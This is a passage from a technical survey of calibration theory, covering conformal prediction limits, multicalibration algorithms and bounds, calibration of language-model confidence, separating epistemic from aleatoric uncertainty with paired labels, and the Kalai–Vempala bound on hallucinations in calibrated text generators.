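Split conformal prediction achieves this on average over all patients. The doctor fits a predictive model to half of the past patients, tests it on the other half, and records how far each prediction was from the actual result. If there are 99 patients in the second half, the doctor takes the 95th smallest of these errors and uses a range that extends that far on either side of the model's prediction for the new patient. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is a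 95% chance that the range contains the result. The method is distribution-free because it only requires the new patient to come from the same population as the old ones.

Barber and colleagues point out that ranges that are right 95% of the time on average might always be wrong for patients under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older ones. The doctor could instead require a 95% chance that the range is right for each patient, given their age, family history and symptoms. But Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that when such features vary continuously, a distribution-free method can guarantee this only if its ranges are infinitely long on average.

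No past patient had exactly the same features as the new one, so the past records would almost certainly look the same even if people with those features reacted to the drug with a rise of 50 mmHg. A method that must work for every possible population therefore has to include a rise of 50 mmHg in its range with a 95% chance, and the same argument applies to every other number. Lee and Ren (2025) also give this explanation in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. A case that never occurs twice has no frequency to compare with its stated probability.

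Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. Suppose the ranges must be right 95% of the time within every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. The doctor can achieve this by giving everyone a 99.5% range. Then 0.5% of patients get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one subgroup containing 10% of patients, they make up 5% of it. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, these ranges are about 43% longer than 95% ranges. Extending the guarantee to subgroups as small as 1% of patients would make them about 78% longer.

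Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this seemingly crude solution. The subgroups include every possible collection of patients, however dissimilar, so one of them may contain all the errors. A patient would probably care only about people like themselves, and Barber and colleagues show that shorter ranges are possible if the guarantee covers only a simple family of subgroups, such as patients within some distance of each other.

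### Scores that never repeat

Confidence calibration has the same problem when a system gives almost every question a different score. Developers often try to correct a trained model's confidence using a sample of graded answers. Platt scaling passes each score through an S-shaped curve fitted to the sample, while temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities. Both methods are one-to-one, so questions with different scores still have different scores afterward.

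*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that no one-to-one correction of a model's scores can guarantee calibration for every model and every source of questions, even with unlimited graded answers. With such a correction, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability must allow an error of at least 20 percentage points. In general, distribution-free calibration requires a system to use at most countably many different scores, which means they could be written in a list, possibly an endless one. This rules out a score that can take any value between 0 and 1.

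Developers can use binning, which sorts the scores into, say, ten bins and reports, for every question in a bin, the fraction of that bin's graded answers that were right. With 1,000 graded answers in each bin, a bound by Gupta and colleagues gives a 90% chance that all ten reported fractions are within about seven percentage points of the true fractions. With 10,000 in each bin, the margin falls to about two points.

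Despite the theorem, Platt scaling can work well in practice. Accuracy usually changes gradually with the score, so a smooth curve can fit it well and keep distinctions that binning throws away. But Platt scaling relies on the assumption that accuracy follows such a curve. Binning has a guarantee without that assumption because it treats different questions in the same bin as if they were the same.

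### Randomizing for each individual

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) studies forecasts of a number, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure. A forecaster is individually calibrated if, for each patient, the actual change has a 50% chance of falling below the stated median, a 90% chance of falling below the stated 90th percentile, and so on.

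They prove that no test on a finite set of data can verify individual calibration for a forecaster that doesn't randomize. The reason is that two different worlds can produce data that look the same. In one, chance decides each patient's result, with the probabilities the forecaster states. In the other, each patient's result was settled in advance, but the results are just as spread out across patients. Because no patient appears twice, the data can't distinguish these worlds, so a test that passes the forecaster in one also passes it in the other. But in the second world the forecaster isn't individually calibrated, since each patient's result is certain to be on one particular side of the median the forecaster stated for them.

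A forecaster that randomizes can be individually calibrated in both worlds, but its forecasts can still contain very little information. For example, it could toss a coin each day and announce a median temperature for tomorrow of either −100°C or +100°C. The real temperature would then always have a 50% chance of falling below the stated median.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train a neural network to produce randomized forecasts that are both individually calibrated and as narrow as possible. In their experiments on crime rates, putting more weight on calibration improved it in the worst-served groups but made the forecasts wider. They also simulated a bank that lends according to forecasts of creditworthiness. The bank did better with the randomized forecasts when customers exploited its mistakes, but worse when they applied at random.

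The method works best when the features almost determine the outcome and the uncertainty comes mainly from the model's ignorance. Its guarantee applies only to single draws, so it no longer holds if a user averages several forecasts for the same patient.

### Checking rules

Groups of questions fall between the full set and a single question, and they are large enough to have frequencies. Forecasting theorists first studied them as groups of days. Foster and Vohra illustrate Dawid's idea with a repeating pattern of two dry days and two rainy ones. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and remains so if we check odd and even days separately. But it rains on every day that follows two dry days, so the forecaster is not calibrated on those days.

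A checking rule picks out the days on which to compare forecasts with outcomes. It may depend only on past weather, as in this example, or also on the forecast, as in "days after two dry days when the forecast is below 50%". Lehrer proved that a forecaster can pass any countable list of rules that depend only on past weather, whatever the weather does. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this to rules that also depend on the forecast. The list can include every rule a computer program could carry out.

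This result does not establish how many days the forecaster needs to pass any particular rule. It also doesn't guarantee that the forecaster will pass rules outside the list. According to Foster and Vohra, forecasts that passed every rule, including those no program could carry out, would have to match future weather as well as past weather, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can't do that.

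### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, brought the idea to machine learning out of a concern for fairness. Suppose a bank gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These forecasts are calibrated for the community, but they harm its creditworthy members. Checking calibration only for the whole community would miss this harm, so the forecasts must also be calibrated for smaller groups within it.

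Multicalibration requires calibration within every group of people in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A forecaster is α-calibrated on a group S if, after setting aside at most a fraction α of S, the average true probability among the remaining members who received a forecast of v is within α of v, for every probability v. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection. The definition allows a small fraction of S to be set aside because some forecasts may apply to too few people to check.

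If the collection included each person as a separate group, a multicalibrated forecaster would have to state everyone's true probability, which it cannot do for the reasons above. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore use groups that contain at least a share γ of the population and that a simple computation can identify, such as all people who share four given attributes.

Their method starts from any set of forecasts and corrects them in a loop:

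1. Find a group and a level of confidence for which the average outcome differs from the average forecast by more than α, ignoring combinations with too few cases.
2. Shift all the forecasts in that combination by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such combination is left.

Each correction can upset an earlier one, because the groups overlap. The loop still ends, because every correction lowers the squared error. Suppose a combination contains a share w of all cases and its average outcome exceeds its average forecast by d, which may be negative. Adding d to a forecast p changes its squared error from (y − p)² to

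(y − p − d)² = (y − p)² − 2d(y − p) + d².

The average of y − p over the combination is d, so adding d to each p there changes the average squared error by −2d² + d² = −d². The combination makes up a fraction w of all cases, so the Brier score over all cases falls by w·d².

The Brier score is always between 0 and 1, so the loop can't continue forever. If α is 0.1 and the method ignores combinations with less than 0.1% of the cases, every correction lowers the score by at least 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001. The loop therefore makes at most 100,000 corrections, and usually far fewer.

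### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 70% confidence in each answer and gets 700 right. It is calibrated overall, but it is overconfident on medicine, where it gets 60% right, and underconfident on geography, where it gets 80% right. It also does worse on rare subjects within each topic.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, common subjects | 300 | 210 | 70% |
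| Medicine, rare subjects | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Geography, common subjects | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Geography, rare subjects | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The collection contains four groups, which are all questions, medicine, geography and rare subjects. With α at 5 percentage points, and always making the correction that lowers the Brier score most, the method takes four steps:

| Step | Questions corrected | Number | Old confidence | New confidence | Brier score afterwards |
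|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 70% | | 0.210 |
| 1 | Rare subjects at 70% | 400 | 70% | 55% | 0.201 |
| 2 | Geography at 70% | 300 | 70% | 90% | 0.189 |
| 3 | Medicine at 55% | 200 | 55% | 45% | 0.187 |
| 4 | Geography at 55% | 200 | 55% | 65% | 0.185 |

The common medical questions stay at 70%, which was already right for them. The list of groups didn't include "rare subjects in medicine", but the method still corrected those questions because the overlap between the listed groups revealed the error.

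The corrections also improve refinement because the group labels add information, whereas relabelling a constant confidence could not improve it. After the corrections, the system has four levels of confidence, and its answers at 90% are much safer to rely on than those at 45%.

If "rare subjects" had not been on the list, the method would have stopped after setting medicine to 60% and geography to 80%, with a Brier score of 0.200. The model would be calibrated on both topics but would still assign 60% confidence to its answers to rare medical questions, though it gets only 45% of them right. Multicalibration can leave a model miscalibrated on an unlisted group if the error does not show up in the listed groups.

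### What it costs

Adding many more groups takes little extra data. Leaving out constants, the method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) graded examples, where |C| is the number of groups, α is the allowed calibration error and γ is the size of the smallest group. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure, but halving α multiplies it by about 45. Halving γ multiplies it by about 2.8.

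Each correction changes which combinations the method checks next, so if it kept using the same examples, it could fit chance patterns in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which are designed to keep results from depending too much on any one example.

The basic method checks every group, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by answers to four of them. Checking them all is unnecessary if a program can quickly find a group whose membership is correlated with the forecaster's errors. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is about as hard as multicalibration itself. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method needs time that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups for some collections.

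The method can make an existing model's forecasts multicalibrated while raising their squared error at most slightly, and if it changes the forecasts a lot, they become more accurate. Other fairness requirements can conflict with accuracy, for instance by demanding equal error rates for two groups when the event is more common in one of them.

### Groups against an adversary

The results so far assume that the graded examples and the new cases come from the same source. If an adversary instead chooses the outcomes one at a time, the forecaster has to randomize, as it does for ordinary calibration. Known methods then keep the worst group's total calibration error over T forecasts to about T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The number of groups again matters little, since going from ten to a million multiplies the bound by about 2.4.

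For a few groups defined only by the question, the forecaster can do as well as in ordinary calibration. With three groups, for example, there are at most eight patterns of overlap, and the forecaster can run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration method for each pattern. Dagan and colleagues showed that ordinary methods can beat T^(2/3), so the forecaster can also beat it in this case, which raised the question of whether the same is possible for multicalibration in general.

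*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three non-overlapping groups are enough to force an error of order T^(2/3) over T days, if group membership may depend on the forecast. Running a separate copy of the forecasting algorithm for each group doesn't work here, because a day's group isn't determined until the forecast is chosen.

The proof tells the forecaster the true chance of rain every day. This chance cycles through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 25% and 75%, and rain falls independently with the stated chance. An honest forecaster simply repeats it. Under ordinary calibration, a dishonest forecaster can do better by cancelling old errors. The three groups prevent this by separating the days according to how the forecast compares with the true chance:

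- "overshoots", where the forecast is too high by at least a small margin η
- "undershoots", where it is too low by at least η
- "honest" forecasts, which are within η of the true chance

The margin η is of order 1/T^(1/3), and small enough that honest forecasts for different chances of rain never coincide.

If the forecaster often overshoots, the gaps in the overshoot group have the same sign on average, so they add up instead of cancelling. Each gap adds at least η to the calibration error, so overshooting on a fixed share of the T days adds about ηT, which is of order T^(2/3). The same is true of undershoots.

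If the forecaster is mostly honest, luck adds up to an error of order T^(2/3) across the T^(1/3) different chances of rain, as it can for the rounding strategy in Hart's proof. The forecaster can adjust its honest forecasts slightly to offset bad luck, but η is so small that this can remove only part of the error.

The difference in rate between multicalibration and ordinary calibration is negligible in practice, since the best known exponent for ordinary calibration is only just below 2/3. The result matters because it settles the rate for multicalibration, while the rate for ordinary calibration is still unknown.

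Groups that depend only on the question can force nearly the same error, but the number of groups has to grow with T. In the paper's construction, it grows like the cube of log T.

### Language models

A language model's calibration can differ greatly between groups of questions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy for LLaMA3, an open model from Meta, was 4.6 percentage points in English but 23.1 points in other languages. A calibration score from English questions would therefore have been of little use to most people using the model in other languages. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

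Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied multicalibration to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They gave it questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two short-answer benchmarks (TriviaQA and PopQA). In a separate step, they showed it each question with the model's own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Its starting confidence was the probability it gave to "True" relative to "False".

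They then corrected this confidence using two kinds of groups. For the first, a program sorted the questions by wording into between 27 and 42 overlapping topics per benchmark. For the second, another language model read the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before each answer and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or treated several answers as plausible.

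Grouping answers by reasoning revealed errors that cancelled out within topics, like those on rare subjects in the worked example. After correction by topic alone, answers about computer security with 70–80% confidence looked well calibrated, since their average confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy was 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the model had seriously considered more than one answer, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both sets.

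The next table gives Brier scores on questions that Fedorova and colleagues had not used for the corrections. The second row follows from the model's accuracy.

| Confidence | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant, equal to accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| One set of bins for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
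| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The uncorrected confidence was worse than a constant confidence on every benchmark. Ordinary binning made it better than the constant, but only slightly on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, so the model's own judgment of its answers carried little information there. Most of the useful information came from the groups. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

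This only requires the written reasoning to be statistically related to the errors, not to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Even simple measurements, such as the length of the reasoning and how often it used words like "perhaps", gave part of the improvement.

Large errors remained in some topics. On PopQA, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst topic was 0.436 with ordinary binning and 0.096 with both kinds of groups. These figures correspond to typical gaps of about 66 and 31 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise, because the smallest topics have only around 40 test questions, divided among several levels of confidence.

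Adding a group can make the final forecasts worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example in which an extra group leads the method to give different kinds of questions the same confidence. The errors that remain in each group are then too small to trigger a correction.

The corrections can also fail on new kinds of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions. When Fedorova and colleagues applied corrections learned on PopQA to MMLU, the Brier score worsened from 0.233 to 0.269 with both topic and reasoning groups, and to 0.432 with topic groups alone. In the other eleven pairings of benchmarks, using both kinds of groups improved on the uncorrected confidence. The reasoning groups alone usually transferred best, perhaps because signs of uncertainty mean much the same thing in any subject.

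Even a distribution-free guarantee requires the graded examples and the new questions to come from the same source. Gupta and colleagues show that developers can sometimes relax this requirement by giving more weight to graded examples of the kinds of questions that have become more common. The developers must know or estimate how the mix of questions has changed, and the chance of a correct answer to any given question must have stayed the same. Reweighting can't help with kinds of questions that are missing from the graded examples.

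## Separating a system's own ignorance from chance

Even a forecaster that is calibrated within every group can assign a probability of 50% for two different reasons. A language model might assign 50% to both "this fair coin will land heads" and "digit 5,641 of π is odd". The uncertainty is aleatoric (due to chance) for the coin and epistemic (due to ignorance) for the digit, which a short computation would settle. A user who sees only "50%" can't tell which question is worth looking up.

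A second-order forecast, which is a probability distribution over probabilities, can express the difference. Its average is the ordinary forecast. For the coin, the model should put all its weight on 50%. For the digit, it should put half on 0% and half on 100%, because the statement is either false or true. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the forecast for a mixture of chance and ignorance as spread broadly over the whole range. A bent coin that nobody has tossed would be an example of such a mixture.

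### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a system assigns a 50% chance of yes to each of many yes-or-no questions. In the "coin world", each question really does have a 50% chance of yes. In the "fact world", half the questions have a 0% chance of yes and half have a 100% chance, but the system can't tell which are which. The developers see one answer, or label, for each question, and no question repeats. In both worlds, about half the labels are yes, with no pattern the system can detect. As in Zhao and colleagues' proof about individual calibration, nobody can use such data to tell which world produced it, however many questions there are.

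This also limits any score. Let L(R, 1) be the penalty for reporting the second-order forecast R when the label is yes, and L(R, 0) the penalty when it is no. If the system believes in a distribution of chances with average m, it expects the penalty

m·L(R, 1) + (1 − m)·L(R, 0).

This formula depends on the belief only through its average, so a system that believes it is in the coin world and one that believes it is in the fact world get the best expected score from the same reports. Their honest reports differ, so no score based on single labels can be strictly proper for second-order forecasts.

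### What training on single labels rewards

Engineers had proposed several losses for training second-order forecasters before anyone proved this. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined two common kinds. One takes an ordinary loss and averages it over the second-order forecast. With the Brier score, a forecast with average m and variance v then has the loss

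(m − y)² + v.

The variance only increases the loss. In the fact world, the honest report has variance ¼ and a loss of 0.5, while a system that reports with certainty that every chance is exactly 50% has a loss of 0.25. If a coin has landed heads on its only toss, the forecast with the lowest loss is certainty that it always lands heads.

The other kind of loss adds a penalty, called a regulariser, for departing from a uniform distribution over all chances. This stops the system from always claiming certainty, but the uncertainty it reports then depends on how heavily the engineers weight the penalty. Bengs and colleagues simulated 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. They measured the spread of the best-scoring forecast by its entropy over 1,000 narrow ranges of probability. This entropy is 0 for a forecast concentrated in one range and 9.97 for a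 uniform one.

| Weight of the penalty | Entropy, fair coin | Entropy, 5% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 4.85 |

A Bayesian who started from a uniform prior would end with an entropy of about 2.7 for the fair coin and 1.5 for the 5% coin, because the same number of tosses gives a more precise estimate of a chance near 0 or 1. A weight of 0.5 gives about the right answer for the fair coin, and a weight of 0.1 does for the 5% coin. To choose the right weight, the engineers would already have to know the coin's bias.

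Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the criticism from these losses to second-order scoring in general, including forecasts of numbers. They concluded that no loss seems to reward honest second-order reports the way proper scoring rules reward honest ordinary ones. One of their theorems is too strong as stated, because it would also rule out applying the Brier score to the forecast's average. That score is proper but not strictly proper, since it rewards an honest average but doesn't depend on the reported spread. This problem doesn't affect the conclusion about strictly proper scores, which follows from the formula for the expected penalty.

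The result concerns what can be rewarded or checked using single labels. A Bayesian system can still calculate its epistemic uncertainty from a prior, which is why Bengs and colleagues think that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian. But then the answer depends on the prior. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained several standard methods on a pattern that their assumptions didn't allow for. A Bayesian method and an ensemble (a set of separately trained models) both became highly confident in wrong probabilities as the data grew.

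*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a weaker test that needs only single labels. Among the questions that receive the same second-order forecast, the frequency of yes must equal the forecast's average. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because forecasts with the same average but different spreads must each meet the condition separately. A system would fail if yes were less frequent for its wide forecasts than for its narrow ones with the same average. But Hoarau proves that if a system passes, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond the average. A system in the coin world could report "half on 0%, half on 100%" for every question and pass, although it would be wrong about the source of its uncertainty.

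### A second label

Now suppose the developers collect two independent labels for each question. In the coin world, they toss each coin twice. In the fact world, both labels are always the same.

| Labels | Coin world | Fact world |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |
| Both no | 25% | 50% |

The same calculation works for less extreme worlds. If a question has chance p, both labels are yes with probability p². The variance of the chances across questions is therefore the frequency of "both yes" minus the square of the overall frequency of yes. It is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the coin world and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the fact world. If half the questions had a 30% chance and half a 70% chance, both labels would be yes for 29% of questions, and the variance would be 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04.

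Pairs also restore the incentive to be honest. A second-order forecast implies a probability for each row of the table, so developers can score it with an ordinary proper score. Adding up the squared errors over the three rows gives these expected penalties:

| Report | In the coin world | In the fact world |
|---|---|---|
| "Every chance is 50%" | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| "Half are 0%, half are 100%" | 1 | 0.5 |

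The honest report gets the lower penalty in each world. With only one label, both reports imply the same 50% forecast, so this method would score them equally.

Bengs and colleagues also objected to second-order learning because a question has only one true chance, so there seems to be no true distribution of chances for the forecast to match. Ahdritz and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the forecast with a group of questions that all receive that forecast from the system. The true chances of those questions have a distribution, and its spread shows how much the system loses by not telling them apart. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense depends on the system as well as on the world. A system that learned to separate the true statements in the fact world from the false ones would have none.

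### Higher-order calibration

A second-order forecaster is **higher-order calibrated** if each distribution it states equals the actual distribution of chances among the questions given that forecast. Those chances can't be observed directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a version that can be tested with data. A k-snapshot is a set of k independent labels for one question, recorded as the fraction that are yes. The forecaster is k-th-order calibrated if, among questions with the same forecast, each possible fraction occurs as often as the forecaster stated. For k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

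The guarantee applies to a standard way of dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. If G(p) measures how uncertain an event with chance p is, the total uncertainty is G of the average forecast, the aleatoric part is the average of G(p) over the second-order forecast, and the epistemic part is the remainder. Any second-order forecaster can calculate these numbers, even if they don't match the true uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that under higher-order calibration, the aleatoric part equals the average of G over the true chances of the questions that receive the forecast. The epistemic part then measures how far those chances lie from their average. The result requires no assumptions about the data distribution, but it does not show how the uncertainty divides for any single question in the group.

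Two labels are enough if G is the Brier entropy, 4p(1 − p), which runs from 0 for a certain event to 1 for a fair coin. Two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average Brier entropy is twice the rate of disagreement.

| Chances of yes | Labels disagree | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 42% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
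| Half 0%, half 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two labels per question are not enough to determine the average Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and isn't a simple function of p and p². Suppose 8% of questions have a 0% chance of a yes, 84% have a 50% chance and 8% have a 100% chance. The average and variance of p are the same as in the middle row, so pairs of labels look identical in both worlds, but the average Shannon entropy is 0.84 bits instead of 0.88. Three labels also look identical in this example. Four labels differ, because all four are yes for 13.3% of questions in the new world and 12.4% in the middle row. In general, k labels give the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a moderate k allows a good approximation to Shannon entropy, but the permitted calibration error shrinks exponentially as k grows.

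Snapshot frequencies can differ from the distribution of chances. In the coin world, where every real chance is ½, 25% of pairs have a fraction of 0, 50% have ½ and 25% have 1. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), which tests models on data with known probabilities, measured this gap in a credit-risk task. With two labels per case, the forecasts were 0.017 away from the true snapshot frequencies but 0.144 away from the true distribution of chances. Almost all of the 0.144 came from using so few labels. For yes-or-no questions, Ahdritz and colleagues' bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√k, where k is the number of labels per question, and reaches five percentage points at 100 labels.

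Developers can reach k-th-order calibration by sorting questions into groups and reporting the snapshot frequencies in each group. For pairs of yes-or-no labels, a bound by Ahdritz and colleagues shows that about 1,000 pairs per group are enough to estimate these frequencies to within five percentage points on average, with 95% confidence. With ten possible answers and ten labels per question, the same formula gives about 13 million snapshots per group.

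Grouping also loses distinctions, as binning does for ordinary confidence. Instead of grouping, Ciosek and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to the mean and variance that a system reports. They then fit smooth curves relating the reports to the real means and variances. From n pairs, they can estimate the calibration error of the noisy reports to within about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can do fundamentally better. The same curves can correct the reports. Without noise, groups or some other restriction, the worst-case estimation error may not shrink at all, however many pairs the developers collect.

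### Training a model to cheat

Johnson and colleagues use the second label during training. They train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. Their reasoning is that looking at a classmate's answer in an exam helps a student only if the student doesn't already know the subject.

Once trained, the model needs no second answer from outside. It computes the probability p(y) of its own answer y, then pretends that someone else gave that answer and computes the new probability p(y | y). The variance of the true chance is

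p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y)).

In the coin world, seeing one toss of a fair coin doesn't change the forecast for the next, so the variance is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In the fact world, seeing one answer determines the next, so the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its means and variances are calibrated as second-order reports. If such a model reports 50% with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the questions given those values have a true chance between 40% and 60%.

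The test used small photographs, some of them ambiguous, each labelled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual average squared error. The two should be equal.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder | Actual, harder |
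|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), as if each picture had one fixed label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight models | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version while its reported uncertainty stayed the same. Eight models trained in the same way can all make the same mistake, which their disagreement doesn't reveal. Training on pairs didn't reduce the errors much, but it made the model's estimate of them far more accurate.

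In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend the method to numerical measurements, such as wind tunnel readings. They also prove that entering the first measurement twice can't replace taking a second one. A model trained on copies learns only the total uncertainty, because the copies agree even when a real second measurement would differ.

Some questions can only be labeled once. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a patient has only one medical outcome. Another patient with similar symptoms isn't a second draw from the same probability distribution. Two labels are available when two doctors read the same scan, or when a large model answers the same question twice to train a smaller one. But the doctors' labels measure how much doctors disagree, which may differ from how uncertain the patient's recovery is.

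### Questions with settled answers

Most factual questions that people ask language models have a settled answer. The capital of a country doesn't vary from one draw to the next, so an accurate second label only repeats the first. None of the uncertainty about such a question is aleatoric, so a calibrated confidence of p already implies an epistemic variance of p(1 − p). If a model is right on 70% of the questions to which it gives 70% confidence, that confidence correctly measures its ignorance without any second-order forecast. The impossibility result therefore doesn't limit what can be learned about the model's ignorance on these questions, provided that the developers know the answers are settled.

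Separating the two kinds of uncertainty still helps when the model writes free text, where a true answer can take many forms. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on randomly chosen true statements about the digits of π, such as "that's an even number" or the digit's name spelled out. Any one statement has a low probability even if the model knows the digit. To cancel out the uncertainty about wording, they divided p(y), the probability the model gives a statement, by p(y | y), the probability it gives the same statement after seeing it as someone else's answer. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, one spelling of "seven" had probabilities of 0.22% and 2.4%. The ratio is 0.094, a sign that the model was guessing.

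For a model that is calibrated on pairs, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of its answers that the source of the training data would never give. In the experiment, the share of false statements was usually slightly below this limit. Some ratios exceeded 1, which would be impossible for a perfectly calibrated model, and a few exceeded 10,000, mostly when the sampled answer was garbled. Filtering answers by how far the ratio was from 1 still removed false statements at least as well as the usual methods, including one that samples many answers and checks how many agree in meaning.

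The limit concerns what the source would say, and the source isn't always right. If everyone who writes about a topic repeats the same misconception, a second label agrees with the first, and the model gains nothing by cheating. Its ratio is then close to 1 and its reported ignorance close to zero, although the answer is false. Mistakes that differ from writer to writer instead look like chance in the answer itself. Paired labels can show that a model knows what its sources would say, but someone still has to check those sources against the facts.

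## Why calibrated text generators produce falsehoods

A language model can repeat a misconception that appears in its training data. Kalai and Vempala proved that a model calibrated as a generator of text would still state falsehoods about some kinds of facts even if every document in that data were true. Developers can estimate the rate of these falsehoods from the training data.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word of existing text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The theorems below concern pretraining.

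### Predicting text and stating facts

Suppose people often post online about what they had for lunch. A phone keyboard that predicts text should then suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes lunch reports about named strangers from scratch, nearly all of them will be false.

Multiplying a language model's next-word probabilities together gives the probability it assigns to a whole text, which is also its chance of generating that text. If reports of what someone ate for lunch make up 1% of real text, a good predictor gives them a total probability of about 1%, so it writes them about 1% of the time.

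Calibration on single words isn't enough to make a text generator produce falsehoods. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is naturally calibrated word by word, but it mostly produces gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration over statements and treat all wordings of a fact as the same statement. Their generator is calibrated if, among the statements it produces with probability z, the average probability under the training distribution is also z.

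### Estimating what the training data left out

The bound depends on how often a new document from the same source would state a fact that is missing from the training data. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates it by counting the facts that appear there exactly once.

Suppose 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 300 of them state a fact that no other document mentions. If we remove a document at random, there is a 30% chance that its fact appears in none of the other 999. A new document is in almost the same position relative to the original 1,000, so the chance that it states an unseen fact is also about 30%. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, and its error with n documents is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, for any distribution of facts.

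### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala assume that each training document states at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. They also assume "regularity", which means that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. Their simplest bound then holds with at least 99% probability:

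hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

If the Good–Turing estimate is 30%, the source puts about 30% of its probability on facts that are not in the training data. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its probability on statements that are not in that data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, so about 30% of the statements it generates are hallucinations.

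The regularity assumption fails when facts follow a pattern. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and correctly guess lunches it had never read about. Kalai and Vempala also prove a bound under a looser version of the assumption, but that bound is too weak to be useful when many facts are predictable.

### Calibration at a single threshold

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker kind of calibration. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| members. Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the training distribution, which contains no errors, and let q(x) be its probability under the model. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The calibration gap is

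δ = |q(T) − p(T)|.

If 70% of the texts the model generates are in T, but only 60% of texts from the training distribution are, then δ is 0.10. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling texts from both the model and the training distribution.

A model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible texts gives each one a probability of 1/(|V| + |E|). This is below 1/|E|, so T is empty and δ = 0.

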